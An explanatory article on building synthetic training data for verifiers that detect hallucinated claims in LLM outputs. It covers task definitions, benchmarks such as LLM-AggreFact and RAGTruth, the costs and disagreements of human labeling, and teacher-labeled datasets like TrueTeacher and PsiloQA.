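# Synthetic training data for models that check whether LLM outputs are faithful to their sources

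## What a verifier does and what its training examples contain

Large language models (LLMs) are trained on very large amounts of text and write text on request. They often work from a source, such as a report to summarise, a meeting transcript, or passages that a search engine has just fetched (the last case is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). Their output is usually fluent, but it may include statements that have no basis in the source. Researchers call these statements hallucinations and build verifiers to catch them. A verifier is a model that checks whether the source, or grounding document, supports a claim that an LLM wrote.

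Training a verifier requires many correctly labeled claims. Human labeling is slow and costs money, so much recent training data is synthetic. A strong LLM, called the teacher model, supplies the labels, the reasoning behind them, or the hallucinated claims themselves. The data must contain different things depending on exactly what the verifier has to decide.

### The task

Take a short document:

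> The Harlow Street library reopened on 3 March after nine months of building work. The work cost £2.1 million. The council paid two thirds of the bill, and a local charity paid the rest.

And three claims about it:

- "The council paid £1.4 million towards the work." The document supports this, although the figure appears nowhere in it. A reader has to combine two sentences and multiply.
- "The building work took two years." The document contradicts this.
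- "The library now has a café." The document neither confirms this nor rules it out.

Most verifiers have only two possible outputs, so the second and third claims get the same verdict. *MiniCheck* (2024), a paper on training small verifiers with synthetic data, defines the task as a function M(D, c) that takes a document D and a claim c and returns 1 for supported or 0 for unsupported. It drops the separate class for contradictions because they are rare in its test data. The model first produces a score, usually between 0 and 1, and a threshold (normally 0.5) turns it into a verdict.

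When there are several documents, the verifier checks the claim against each one and keeps the highest result:

verdict(c) = max over j of M(D_j, c)

One supporting document is therefore enough, so a claim passes even if another document contradicts it. The rule also assumes that a single document holds all the evidence. If one page gave the cost of the library and another gave the council's share, both checks would return 0 and the £1.4 million claim would fail. Joining the documents into one input solves this, though it was never necessary for the datasets in *MiniCheck*.

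A further assumption is that each sentence makes sense alone, which isn't true of a sentence like "He was 25 years old." In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) address this by judging the meaning a sentence has in its context. In this example, the meaning is that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out.

The main reason for wanting a small verifier is that the number of checks grows quickly. A biography of 110 to 150 words can contain 26 to 41 atomic facts (single pieces of information), and checking each against five documents takes 130 to 205 calls to the verifier.

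### Faithful and true

If the library does have a café, the third claim is true but still hallucinated, because the document doesn't support it. The claim about £1.4 million is faithful even if it is false because the document has the price wrong.

Rashkin and colleagues call a statement s attributable to a source P if a generic hearer would affirm "According to P, s". They leave the reliability of the source to other measures. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same test for its verifier, and counts a claim as hallucinated if it contradicts the document, misinterprets it or cannot be verified from it.

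Some researchers have wanted a less strict standard. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, separated intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material in the document, from extrinsic ones, which add material from elsewhere. In one of their examples, a summary correctly dates a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article never gives the year. They argued that such additions are acceptable when they are true and improve the summary. But over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations they found were wrong, though the summarisers they studied were far weaker than today's.

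In *RAGTruth*, a collection of RAG outputs, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) label a detail that may be true as a hallucination if the source does not support it. They also tag such details so that others can treat them differently. This strict rule is practical for building training data because whoever assigns the label, person or model, can check the detail against the document without knowing whether it is true.

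### Why older entailment data fits badly

Researchers were studying whether one text supports another before LLMs existed, and they call the problem textual entailment, or natural language inference (NLI). In the standard definition, given in *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, a text T entails a hypothesis H if a person reading T would typically infer that H is most likely true. A verifier makes nearly the same judgment, and large human-written NLI datasets already exist.

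ANLI is a common choice of training data for verifiers. Nie, Williams and colleagues built it in *Adversarial NLI* (2019) by giving crowdworkers a passage and one of three labels (entailment, contradiction or neutral) and asking them to write a hypothesis that fit the label but fooled a then-current model. Other people then checked the hypotheses that had fooled the model. ANLI has 162,865 training examples. To train a verifier on them, researchers map both contradiction and neutral to "unsupported".

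The first problem is that the training passages are much shorter than the documents a verifier has to check. ANLI's first two rounds use passages of 250 to 600 characters, and older datasets often use a single sentence. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) traced the poor record of entailment models on summaries to this mismatch. Its method splits the document into sentences, scores each against the summary's sentences, and combines the scores, which helped considerably. But each score still rests on one sentence of the document, and no single sentence about the library supports the £1.4 million claim.

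Real claims also contain more than one fact. In *WiCE*, Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) collected sentences from Wikipedia along with the web pages they cite. On average, a sentence split into 3.0 smaller claims, and its support was spread over 3.1 sentences in a source of about 120. They had excluded sentences that would not split, so these averages describe the more complex claims. In a sample of 50 claims, 68% needed some inference about the situation, compared with 24% and 8% in samples from two older fact-checking datasets, FEVER and VitaminC. More than half of the claims in the *WiCE* development set were only partly supported, and all of these become "unsupported" under a binary label.

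An example in *MiniCheck* shows both difficulties. An LLM summarised an interview by writing that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, but experts disagree. This sentence contains four atomic facts: airlines hold the view about weather, they hold it about labour, experts dispute it about weather, and experts dispute it about labour. In the interview, the expert rejects the excuse about labour but accepts the one about weather. The third fact is therefore unsupported, which makes the whole claim unsupported even though the other three facts hold.

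One could split every claim into separate facts and check each one. Kamoi and colleagues found that splitting improved existing entailment models. *MiniCheck* reports that it made almost no difference for GPT-4 and lowered the score of the paper's own best model by 1.4 points, at two to four times the cost. Splitting seems to help little when a verifier has already learned to look for every fact in a sentence.

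Another weakness of entailment data is that people who write false hypotheses to order leave traces, such as words that appear mostly under one label. A model can learn these traces and ignore the document. ANLI suffers less from this than its predecessors. Models that saw only the hypothesis did poorly on its test sets. The best of the ready-made models that Kamoi and colleagues tried had been trained on ANLI, though it judged 75.1% of whole claims correctly, compared with 92.0% for people. Both *MiniCheck* and *FaithLens* include part of ANLI in their training data.

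### What an example holds and how a model learns from it

A training example can have up to five parts:

| Part | In the library case |
|---|---|
| Document | The three sentences above |
| Claim | "The building work took two years and cost £2.1 million." |
| Binary label | 0 (unsupported) |
| Marked span | "two years" |
| Rationale | "The document gives nine months of building work, so the duration is wrong. The cost is right." |

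The first three are the minimum, and the synthetic data in *MiniCheck* consists of these triples. Marked spans show where the error is. One response in *RAGTruth* tells a pregnant reader to schedule a 3D ultrasound between 20 and 32 weeks for the best pictures, but the source recommends that range for good pictures and 24 to 30 weeks for the best ones. The annotation marks the phrase, names the type of error and quotes the conflicting words. Rationales can be longer, and each training example in *FaithLens* has both a chain of thought, in which the teacher model works through the case, and a shorter explanation for users.

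Fine-tuning is the usual way to learn from such examples. It starts with a model that has already learned language in general. The model reads a document D and a claim c, and training adjusts its weights to make the dataset's label y more probable, which means reducing −log P(y | D, c). If the examples include rationales, the model learns to write both the rationale and the label, word by word.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. In *FaithLens*, the model writes several answers for the same document and claim, and a simple rule gives each answer a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the stored label and 0 otherwise. Further rewards cover the explanation and the format. Training then makes the answers that did better than the rest of their group more likely. Nobody has to supply an example answer to copy, since a program can check the verdict. But if the stored label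 is wrong, both methods teach the model the error.

### Measuring a verifier

Count a hallucinated claim as the thing to detect. True positives (TP) are hallucinated claims that the verifier flags, and false negatives (FN) are those it misses. False positives (FP) are faithful claims that it wrongly flags, and true negatives (TN) are faithful claims that it lets through. Then:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)
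- Recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
- Macro-F1 = (F1 for hallucinated claims + F1 for faithful claims) / 2
- Balanced accuracy = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading when hallucinations are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are hallucinated. Verifier A labels every claim "supported". Verifier B catches 70 of the hallucinated claims and wrongly flags 135 of the 900 faithful ones.

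| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 83.5% |
| Precision | none flagged | 34.1% |
| Recall | 0% | 70.0% |
| F1 (hallucinated) | 0% | 45.9% |
| Macro-F1 | 47.4% | 68.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50.0% | 77.5% |

Accuracy gives a higher score to the verifier that does nothing. Balanced accuracy and macro-F1, in the last two rows, correct this, but they are not interchangeable. If half the claims in the test set were hallucinated and Verifier B's success rate on each kind of claim stayed the same, its balanced accuracy would remain at 77.5%, but its macro-F1 would rise from 68.1% to 77.4%. This is because macro-F1 depends on precision, which changes with how common hallucinations are. Scores from papers that use different measures or different mixes of claims therefore cannot be compared directly.

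### The two main test collections

Much of the evidence on synthetic training data comes from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark introduced in *MiniCheck* that combines ten human-labeled datasets. Its test set has about 13,000 claims.

| Dataset | Where the claims come from | Test claims | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries | 558 | 10% |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries | 558 | 49% |
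| TofuEval-MediaS | LLM summaries of interviews | 726 | 24% |
| TofuEval-MeetB | LLM summaries of city council meetings | 772 | 19% |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences | 358 | 69% |
| REVEAL | Steps in LLM reasoning | 1,710 | 77% |
| ClaimVerify | Answers from generative search engines | 1,088 | 27% |
| FactCheck-GPT | Atomic facts from LLM answers | 1,566 | 76% |
| ExpertQA | Answers to questions written by experts | 3,702 | 20% |
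| LFQA | Long LLM answers to everyday questions | 1,911 | 41% |

Documents average about 100 words in some of these datasets and over 1,800 in ClaimVerify. The benchmark counts middle categories in the original labels, such as "partially supported", as unsupported. It excludes two well-known datasets, HaluEval and SummEdits, because it was meant to test on natural hallucinations and theirs are prompted, meaning that a model wrote them on instruction.

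The headline figure is the unweighted average of balanced accuracy over the datasets, so the 358 claims in WiCE count as much as the 3,702 in ExpertQA. A 770-million-parameter model trained on all of ANLI scored 61.4% on this measure, compared with 50% for guessing, which shows that entailment data is a poor fit for the task.

LLM-AggreFact's web page, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, later added RAGTruth as an eleventh dataset. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) cleaned the benchmark by correcting labels and removing ambiguous claims. *FaithLens* uses this cleaned version, and both papers report macro-F1.

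RAGTruth is also a test collection, but unlike most of the others it includes a large training set. Niu and colleagues gave 2,965 inputs to six 2023 models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, and had annotators mark the hallucinated spans in the 17,790 responses. At least one hallucination appeared in 29.1% of responses for question answering, about 30% for news summarisation, and 68.6% for writing a description of a business from structured data, which raised the overall rate to 43.1%. The rate for business descriptions is high partly because annotators counted it as a hallucination when a model read an empty field as "no".

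Each span belongs to one of four types, depending on whether it conflicts with the source or adds baseless information, and whether the error is evident or subtle. Baseless additions were much more common than conflicts. Niu and colleagues set aside 450 inputs for testing, 150 per task, and left the other 2,515 for training.

RAGTruth scores verifiers in two ways. At the response level, the verifier decides whether a whole response, 131 words on average, contains any hallucination. At the span level, it identifies the hallucinated words, and precision and recall are based on the number of characters that both it and the annotators marked. The span-level task is much harder. A Llama-2-13B model fine-tuned on the human labels had an F1 of 78.7% on responses and 52.7% on spans.

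## Why human faithfulness labels are costly, few and disputed

RAGTruth's annotators had to read each source and what a model wrote about it, then mark every phrase that the source did not support. This takes time, and careful readers still disagree about whether a source supports some claims. When the model is good, labeling also yields fewer examples of hallucination, because most responses contain nothing to mark.

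### What an annotator does

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) includes the annotator instructions for TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 LLM answers to questions about documents. Annotators read the question, the answer and the document, and highlight the phrases in the document that bear on each sentence of the answer. They then label each sentence "supported", "contradicted", "not mentioned" or "supplementary" (for remarks that make no factual claim about the question). If several labels seem equally good, they choose "contradicted" over any other label and "not mentioned" over "supported".

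Much of the guidance is about borderline cases. An annotator who skimmed would probably mark the following three answers as faithful. One says that the US water polo team scored on three of its five extra-player shots, but the article doesn't give the number of attempts, so the right label is "not mentioned". Another describes Pete Docter as Pixar's Chief Creative Officer, which is true, but the article doesn't give his job. A third gives a share price for "today, August 08, 2024". The source has the same price for "today", but its timestamp is 1 August, so the sentence is contradicted.

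A single unsupported sentence makes the whole answer unfaithful, so an annotator who misses one detail can mislabel the answer.

### How RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ went

For RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues hired annotators from a professional vendor at $25 an hour. All had a bachelor's degree in English, communications or a related field. Each task showed one source with the six models' responses, and two annotators marked every response independently. They agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans. Responses on which they differed considerably got a third review. The researchers had made the work easier by keeping only questions about daily life, with three retrieved passages each, and by limiting the business records to eight fields.

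RAGTruth does not report its total labeling cost. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina et al., 2025) estimates that labeling RAGTruth's question-answering part cost roughly $3,000, compared with $535 for labeling a much larger set with GPT-4o. The $3,000 estimate is probably low. Two annotators labeled each of the part's 5,934 responses, which makes 11,868 labels, and at about $25 an hour, $3,000 pays for about 36 seconds per label. A typical task had a 243-word source and six responses of 119 words each. Reading all of that once at 240 words a minute takes four minutes, or 40 seconds per response, before any checking or marking.

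TRIVIA+ was harder to label, mainly because its documents are longer. Chen and colleagues put 18 fluent English speakers through two rounds of training and audited their work. Even then, an individual annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two annotators who agreed were right 89% of the time.

The researchers compensated for this by collecting more votes. In the first round, they had two people label each sentence and added two more at a time, up to six, until there was a clear majority. They then used a statistical model of annotator error to identify and remove several weak annotators, and had three people label each of the remaining examples. If each of three annotators is right 77% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote on a yes-or-no question is right 87% of the time. Tripling the labeling cost therefore raises accuracy by ten points. The gain is smaller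 if annotators tend to get the same sentences wrong.

Raw agreement can also flatter a dataset, because two people who guess will often agree. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, so a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. TRIVIA+ had a kappa of 0.46. RAGTruth's would be about 0.83 if each annotator flagged 43.1% of responses, the share that ended up labeled as hallucinated. That assumption gives P_e = 0.431² + 0.569² = 0.51, and the observed agreement was 91.8%.

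Agreement between annotators doesn't show that they caught every error, because two annotators who both overlook an error also agree. In a later project, RAGTruth++, two annotators independently reviewed 408 of the responses again, and the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, relabeled 2,675 responses from the test set and found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as in the original labels. Some of the increase may come from a stricter standard or from marking shorter spans. Two of the paper's authors also did the *RT4CHART* relabeling themselves, then tested their own detector on it. Still, a tenfold rise in marked spans is hard to explain without many missed errors.

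### When the text allows two verdicts

Adding annotators can correct a slip, because other people usually won't make the same one, but it can't settle a case where the text itself is unclear. The library document from earlier says that the library reopened after nine months of building work. Most readers would infer that it was shut throughout, but it could have closed a month before work began. Two careful annotators could therefore label the claim "The library was closed for nine months" differently without either making a mistake.

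Seo and colleagues tried to separate ambiguity from error. They sampled 1,749 examples from 14 human-labeled datasets, including all eleven in LLM-AggreFact, with roughly equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. Checking them all by hand was impractical, so they used LLMs to choose which to review. Four models judged each example, and at least one disagreed with the human label in 40% of cases. Three LLM judges then assessed the models' reasoning. One checked that it covered the whole claim, another that it led to the stated verdict, and the third that each step was sound. Only the 344 examples that passed all three checks were kept for review.

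Two of the paper's authors read each of these, spending about four minutes on each example. They recorded whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable. At first they agreed on only 52.4% of examples, so they went back over many of the disputed ones to correct their own mistakes. They concluded that 117 examples were mislabeled, 159 were ambiguous, and the model was wrong on the other 68.

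They sorted the ambiguous examples by main cause:

| Kind of ambiguity | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual: the document is incomplete or indirect | 37.7% | The document discusses a photographer called Richardson, and the claim names Terry Richardson |
| Linguistic: the wording has more than one reading | 29.6% | A company says its tweet "was a joke, and no offense was meant", and the claim says it apologised |
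| Knowledge: the verdict depends on an outside fact | 20.1% | The document says H₂O, and the claim says water |
| Numerical: the verdict depends on rounding | 10.1% | The document gives an average weight of 197.9 pounds, and the claim says "around 198" |
| Other | 2.5% | |

Guidelines can settle some of these cases with a rule. Chen and colleagues let annotators look up general terms but not facts about particular people, dates or events. Other projects set different rules, so a training set merged from several datasets will probably contain similar claims with opposite labels.

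The mislabeled and ambiguous examples make up about 16% of the sample, but Seo and colleagues warn against applying this figure to the original datasets. An LLM had already filtered out about 42% of candidate claims because they were too vague to check alone, and nobody reviewed the 1,405 examples where the models produced no convincing case against the label. Most corrections changed a label from unsupported to supported. Unsupported claims fell from 869 to 693, while supported ones rose from 872 to 897. Annotators had apparently missed evidence for a claim more often than they had missed an error, the opposite of what the RAGTruth reviews found. Which mistake is more common seems to depend on the dataset and on how the reviewers look for mistakes.

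Cleaning the data changed which models looked best. Seo and colleagues called the cleaned test set ClearFacts and put the ambiguous examples in a separate set, GrayFacts. These are the macro-F1 scores of the top five models, with their ranks among nine:

| Model | Before cleaning | ClearFacts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
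| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
| Qwen2.5 32B, distilled from R1 | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |
| Llama 3.3 70B, distilled from R1 | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) |

MiniCheck 7B, the only specialised verifier in the group, fell behind three general LLMs. The cleaning may have exaggerated the gap. An example could be corrected or removed only if an LLM disagreed with the human label, so the cleaning removed cases that LLMs tended to "fail" and kept any where LLMs and annotators made the same mistake. Seo and colleagues did not rank the four models that had selected the examples, but o1 is closely related to one of them, o3-mini.

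This selection also helps explain why o1 scored only 9.4 and MiniCheck 30.9 on GrayFacts against the original labels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 gave the same verdict on 85.3% of ClearFacts but only 69.2% of GrayFacts. This is better evidence than those scores that the GrayFacts examples are ambiguous, because it doesn't depend on the human labels.

### Finding enough hallucinations

Training a verifier requires many examples of hallucinated claims, and annotators have to read faithful claims as well to find them. If a fraction p of responses is hallucinated, annotators must label about 1,000 / p responses to find 1,000 hallucinated ones.

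The share of responses that contain hallucinations varies widely between models. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) reports hallucinations in 51.2% of Llama-2-7B's responses and 4.4% of GPT-4's in the question-answering part of RAGTruth. At those rates, finding 1,000 hallucinated responses takes about 1,950 responses from Llama-2-7B or 22,700 from GPT-4.

If two annotators each spend two minutes on a response and earn $25 an hour, labelling that response costs $1.67. Finding the 1,000 hallucinated responses then costs about $3,300 with Llama-2-7B and $37,900 with GPT-4. The two minutes is an illustrative figure, between the 40 seconds it takes just to read a RAGTruth response with its share of the source and the four minutes that Seo and colleagues spent on each disputed example.

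Hallucination rates for newer models depend heavily on the test. Vectara, which sells RAG software, runs a public leaderboard of how often models hallucinate when they summarise articles. On its original version, GPT-5 had a rate of 1.4% and o3-mini-high 0.795%, according to TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did*. On FaithJudge, a leaderboard that also covers question answering and writing from structured data, o3-mini-high had a rate of 12.52% (*EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster*, 2025). Vectara has since moved to a harder set of articles meant to challenge the strongest models. On that version, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rate of 10.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 12.0% as of May 2026, according to CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026).

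| Model and test | Hallucination rate | Responses to label for 1,000 hallucinated | Cost at $1.67 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, RAGTruth questions | 51.2% | 1,950 | $3,300 |
| GPT-4, RAGTruth questions | 4.4% | 22,700 | $37,900 |
| GPT-5, Vectara's original test | 1.4% | 71,400 | $119,000 |
| o3-mini-high, Vectara's original test | 0.795% | 126,000 | $210,000 |
| o3-mini-high, FaithJudge | 12.52% | 8,000 | $13,300 |
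| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Vectara's harder test | 10.4% | 9,600 | $16,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Vectara's harder test | 12.0% | 8,300 | $13,900 |

Only the RAGTruth rates come from human labels. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) explains that Vectara's original leaderboard uses the company's own detection model, while FaithJudge uses an LLM judge with human-annotated examples in its prompt. Both models can make mistakes, and even a few false alarms matter when real hallucinations are rare.

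Based on the table, giving models harder material could save money because they would fail more often. But harder material usually takes longer to check, so the assumed two minutes per response would be too low.

Another option is to select suspicious responses before labeling. Chen and colleagues started with questions that had reference answers and kept those where a large commercial LLM's answer shared very few words with the reference. This raised the share of hallucinated answers in TRIVIA+ to about 35%, although the share for the commercial model alone was still only 18.4%.

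But the filter may discard subtle hallucinations, such as an answer that repeats the reference almost word for word but changes a date. Chen and colleagues checked for this and found detectors did about equally well on answers with extremely low overlap and on those with slightly more. Both groups were below the filter's cut-off, though, so the check doesn't measure how well detectors would do on the answers the filter discarded.

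### Labels go out of date

A company that labels one model's mistakes today may be using a different model next year. Zhang, Gangal and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses*, ran the same GPT-3.5 detector on four datasets of different ages. Its F1 was 0.780 on outputs from models of around 2020 and fell with each newer dataset, reaching 0.130 on one from late 2023 that included GPT-4's outputs. The decline is large enough to take seriously, although some of it may occur because F1 depends on how common hallucinations are, and the datasets also differ in other ways.

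The kinds of mistakes may also differ between models. Shen scored RAGTruth answers by how closely their sentences resembled the retrieved passages. Hallucinated answers resembled the passages slightly less than faithful ones did for the Llama-2 models, but slightly more for GPT-4. One of GPT-4's hallucinated answers closely followed the wording of the passages while adding something they did not contain. A verifier trained on Llama-2's errors could therefore learn to treat close wording as a sign of faithfulness and misjudge such answers from GPT-4. However, the differences were small, and the data included only about 42 hallucinated answers from GPT-4.

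Many human-labeled collections are already out of date because their outputs come from older models. RAGTruth's responses date from 2023, and the TofuEval summaries in LLM-AggreFact come from models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, Vicuna and WizardLM. The age of these outputs doesn't make their labels less accurate, but the collections contain few examples of the mistakes that current models make.

### Long documents and specialist fields

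An annotator can confirm that a claim is supported by finding one passage, but has to search the whole document to establish that it never mentions something. The source documents in TRIVIA+ average 9,300 characters, compared with 1,300 in RAGTruth's question-answering part, and the longest has 94,000. At six characters per word and 240 words a minute, the average TRIVIA+ document takes six and a half minutes to read and the longest takes over an hour. At RAGTruth's wage, each reading of the longest document costs about $27, and several people have to read it.

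Labels can be much cheaper when the sources are short. Zhang and colleagues paid crowdworkers $0.20 per example to check brief chatbot replies against a few listed facts. Agreement was still only moderate, with a kappa of 0.58. About a fifth of the 402 replies did not get a confident verdict, and the researchers left them out of the test set.

Specialist material needs annotators who understand it, and their time costs more. Even experts miss errors and disagree. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), which covers factual errors in medical answers, reports that first-pass annotators missed both major and minor errors that adjudicators later confirmed. An LLM judge helped by suggesting further errors but could not replace the annotators, and the adjudicators sometimes disagreed. A hospital that wants reliable labels may therefore have to pay qualified people for several passes, and a law firm can't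 reuse those labels for legal material.

### Why most human labels go to testing

Because good labels are scarce, researchers usually save them for testing verifiers. One wrong label in a large training set may do little harm, but wrong labels in a test set can put the wrong model first, as the ClearFacts ranking suggests. In TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues consider human-checked labels essential for testing, but they also supply deliberately noisy labels for training because these are closer to what developers usually have.

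Testing alone can use up a labeling budget. If a verifier catches 70% of hallucinations, measuring that rate to within about five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes around 300 hallucinated responses. At GPT-4's hallucination rate in RAGTruth, finding that many means labeling 6,800 responses, and training data would require more. Many test sets are much smaller. Zhang and colleagues' test set has 132 hallucinated replies, which gives a margin of about eight points.

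Little human-labeled data is available for training, especially data with labels that mark exact spans. Rykov and colleagues describe RAGTruth as the only span-level dataset with a labeled training set. Mu-SHROOM, a multilingual collection, has human labels for 1,902 test examples but none for its 3,351 training examples. HalluEntity has 157 labeled biographies, all for testing.

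## Having a strong model label real outputs

If people can't label enough training examples, the obvious substitute is a strong LLM. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect documents. They don't need labels or reference summaries.
2. Have several models, some weak and some strong, summarise the documents or answer questions about them in the ordinary way.
3. Show each document and output to a teacher model and ask whether the document supports the output.
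4. Train a small verifier on the documents, outputs and labels.

Nobody tells the models in step 2 to make mistakes, so their hallucinations are natural and can include errors that a person inventing false claims would never think of. But nobody knows beforehand which outputs are wrong, so every label depends on the teacher's judgment.

The teacher's mistakes do more damage when hallucinations are rare. Suppose a teacher catches 80% of hallucinated responses and wrongly flags 2% of faithful ones. The table applies these figures to three of the hallucination rates given earlier. Each row has enough responses to include 1,000 hallucinated ones.

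| Hallucination rate | Responses | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51.2% (Llama-2-7B) | 1,950 | 800 | 19 | 2% |
| 4.4% (GPT-4) | 22,700 | 800 | 434 | 35% |
| 1.4% (GPT-5) | 71,400 | 800 | 1,408 | 64% |

At GPT-5's rate, most of the responses labeled as hallucinated would be faithful. A developer using this method therefore wants outputs with many errors. TrueTeacher and PsiloQA, the two datasets described next, both take their outputs from models that made a lot of mistakes.

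### TrueTeacher

The method seems to have started with *TrueTeacher* (Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues, 2023). Earlier synthetic datasets were made by altering human-written summaries, for example by swapping names. *TrueTeacher* instead fine-tuned five sizes of the language model T5 on XSum, a collection of one-sentence news summaries, then had all five summarise news articles from another collection, CNN/DailyMail.

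The teacher was FLAN-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Its prompt called the article a "premise" and the summary a "hypothesis", and asked whether the second could be inferred from the first. FLAN-PaLM had already trained on entailment data, so this was a familiar question. It labeled 1,383,462 summaries:

| Summariser | Summaries | Labeled hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 278,141 | 68% |
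| T5-base | 279,657 | 42% |
| T5-large | 277,667 | 30% |
| T5-3B | 274,759 | 17% |
| T5-11B | 273,238 | 14% |

The student was another copy of T5-11B, trained on ANLI and about 951,000 of the new examples, half of them hallucinated. The researchers tested it on five human-labeled summarisation datasets using ROC-AUC, the percentage chance that a verifier scores a random faithful summary above a random hallucinated one. Guessing gives 50. The student scored 87.8, while the same model trained on ANLI alone scored 82.7. The teacher, almost 50 times the student's size, scored 84.9.

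A student can beat the model that labeled its data if some of the teacher's errors are random, because the student can't predict those errors from the text and, over many examples, learns the pattern behind the correct labels. Gekhman and colleagues also point out that their student had only one task to learn and trained on text like that in the tests. A student also beat its teacher on a related task in *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), where Recski, Tóth and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model to find the passages in research papers that answer a query. Its F1 was 53.6, compared with 48.7 for the best of the LLMs they tested, which included the teacher, but the test had only 20 queries.

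Gekhman and colleagues compared TrueTeacher with datasets of altered human summaries, including FactCC and Falsesum, by adding 100,000 examples from each dataset to ANLI. All the examples were based on CNN/DailyMail articles. FactCC uses rules to negate sentences and swap names or numbers, while Falsesum uses a model to rewrite phrases in the summary.

| Data added to ANLI | CNN/DailyMail tests | XSum tests |
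|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 85.0 |
| FactCC | 84.2 | 81.3 |
| Falsesum | 87.8 | 75.4 |
| TrueTeacher | 87.9 | 86.0 |

Falsesum was just as good on the kind of article it came from, but it made the verifier much worse on XSum. Two other datasets of altered summaries also lowered the XSum score, while TrueTeacher raised it by one point. However, TrueTeacher's summarisers were trained on XSum, so its training summaries probably resembled those in the XSum tests even though the articles were different. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the method works in new domains.

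Part of TrueTeacher's advantage is that its labels are more accurate. Altering a summary doesn't always make it false. In one case, Falsesum changed a summary about a fire truck "nearly swallowed by sinkhole" to say it was nearly swallowed by water, which is still true because the sinkhole was full of water. When FLAN-PaLM relabeled Falsesum's examples, the average score over all the tests rose from 80.8 to 85.3. Gekhman and colleagues also kept TrueTeacher's summaries but flipped some labels at random until the labels were about as inaccurate as Falsesum's, and the score was 85.5. TrueTeacher with its own labels scored 86.4, so either better labels or better summaries alone gave most of the gain.

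Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 of FLAN-PaLM's labels, half of each kind, and found 89% correct. Most of the errors were missed hallucinations. Ten of the 50 "faithful" labels were wrong, compared with one of the 50 "hallucinated" labels. To filter out these errors, the researchers asked the model whether it was sure about each summary it had labeled faithful, and dropped those where it answered no. This removed 15% of the data and raised label accuracy by about five points, but the student's score fell from 86.4 to 86.0. They think the labels were already good enough and the student could tolerate some noise. The filter may also have removed difficult, correctly labeled examples that would have been useful for training.

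They also tried the method in other languages. A multilingual model summarised articles in English, French, Spanish and German, and FLAN-PaLM labeled the results. Adding 100,000 of these examples to entailment data raised the average score on a 45-language test from 71.6 to 75.3, with scores improving in 35 languages. Adding the same number of English-only examples raised the average to 73.8. Results for individual languages are unreliable because each had only 70 test summaries. Igbo, for example, rose from 62.2 to 75.7, while Russian fell from 88.8 to 81.2.

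### PsiloQA

TrueTeacher gives each summary a single label. PsiloQA, a dataset by Rykov and colleagues, marks the false words in an answer and covers 14 languages.

It starts with random passages from Wikipedia. For each one, GPT-4o writes an easy, a medium and a hard question, along with the correct answers, in the language of the passage. The questions have to be factual and answerable from the passage, but can't refer to it. Next, 24 open models with at most about nine billion parameters each answer the questions without seeing the passage.

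The models answer from memory because they would make too few mistakes if they could see the passage. For example, one question asks when the lithographer Lillian Richter was born. The passage opens with the answer, 1915, which even a small model could copy. Without the passage, one model answered 1932.

GPT-4o then receives the passage, the question, the correct answer and the model's answer. It copies the model's answer and puts tags around any words that contradict the passage or add new information on the topic, keeping each marked span as short as possible. A program discards examples where the tags don't match or where GPT-4o changed the answer while copying it. Another model, gpt-oss-120B, removes refusals, subjective questions and questions that make no sense alone, such as "What were the set scores in the final match?" The filters removed 6,575 examples in total.

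The final dataset has 63,792 examples for training, 3,355 for validation and 2,897 for testing. About 50,000 examples have one marked span and 14,000 have none. The counts by language are less certain, because Rykov and colleagues describe nearly 23,000 English examples but their list of answering models accounts for only 11,745. German has the fewest examples, at around 1,500.

GPT-4o's labels cost an estimated $535, or 0.8 cents per training example, excluding the cost of running the 24 answering models. The paper calls PsiloQA more than 17 times cheaper than RAGTruth's question-answering labels, which doesn't match its own $3,000 estimate for RAGTruth. By that estimate, PsiloQA's total cost is 5.6 times lower and its cost per answer is about 60 times lower.

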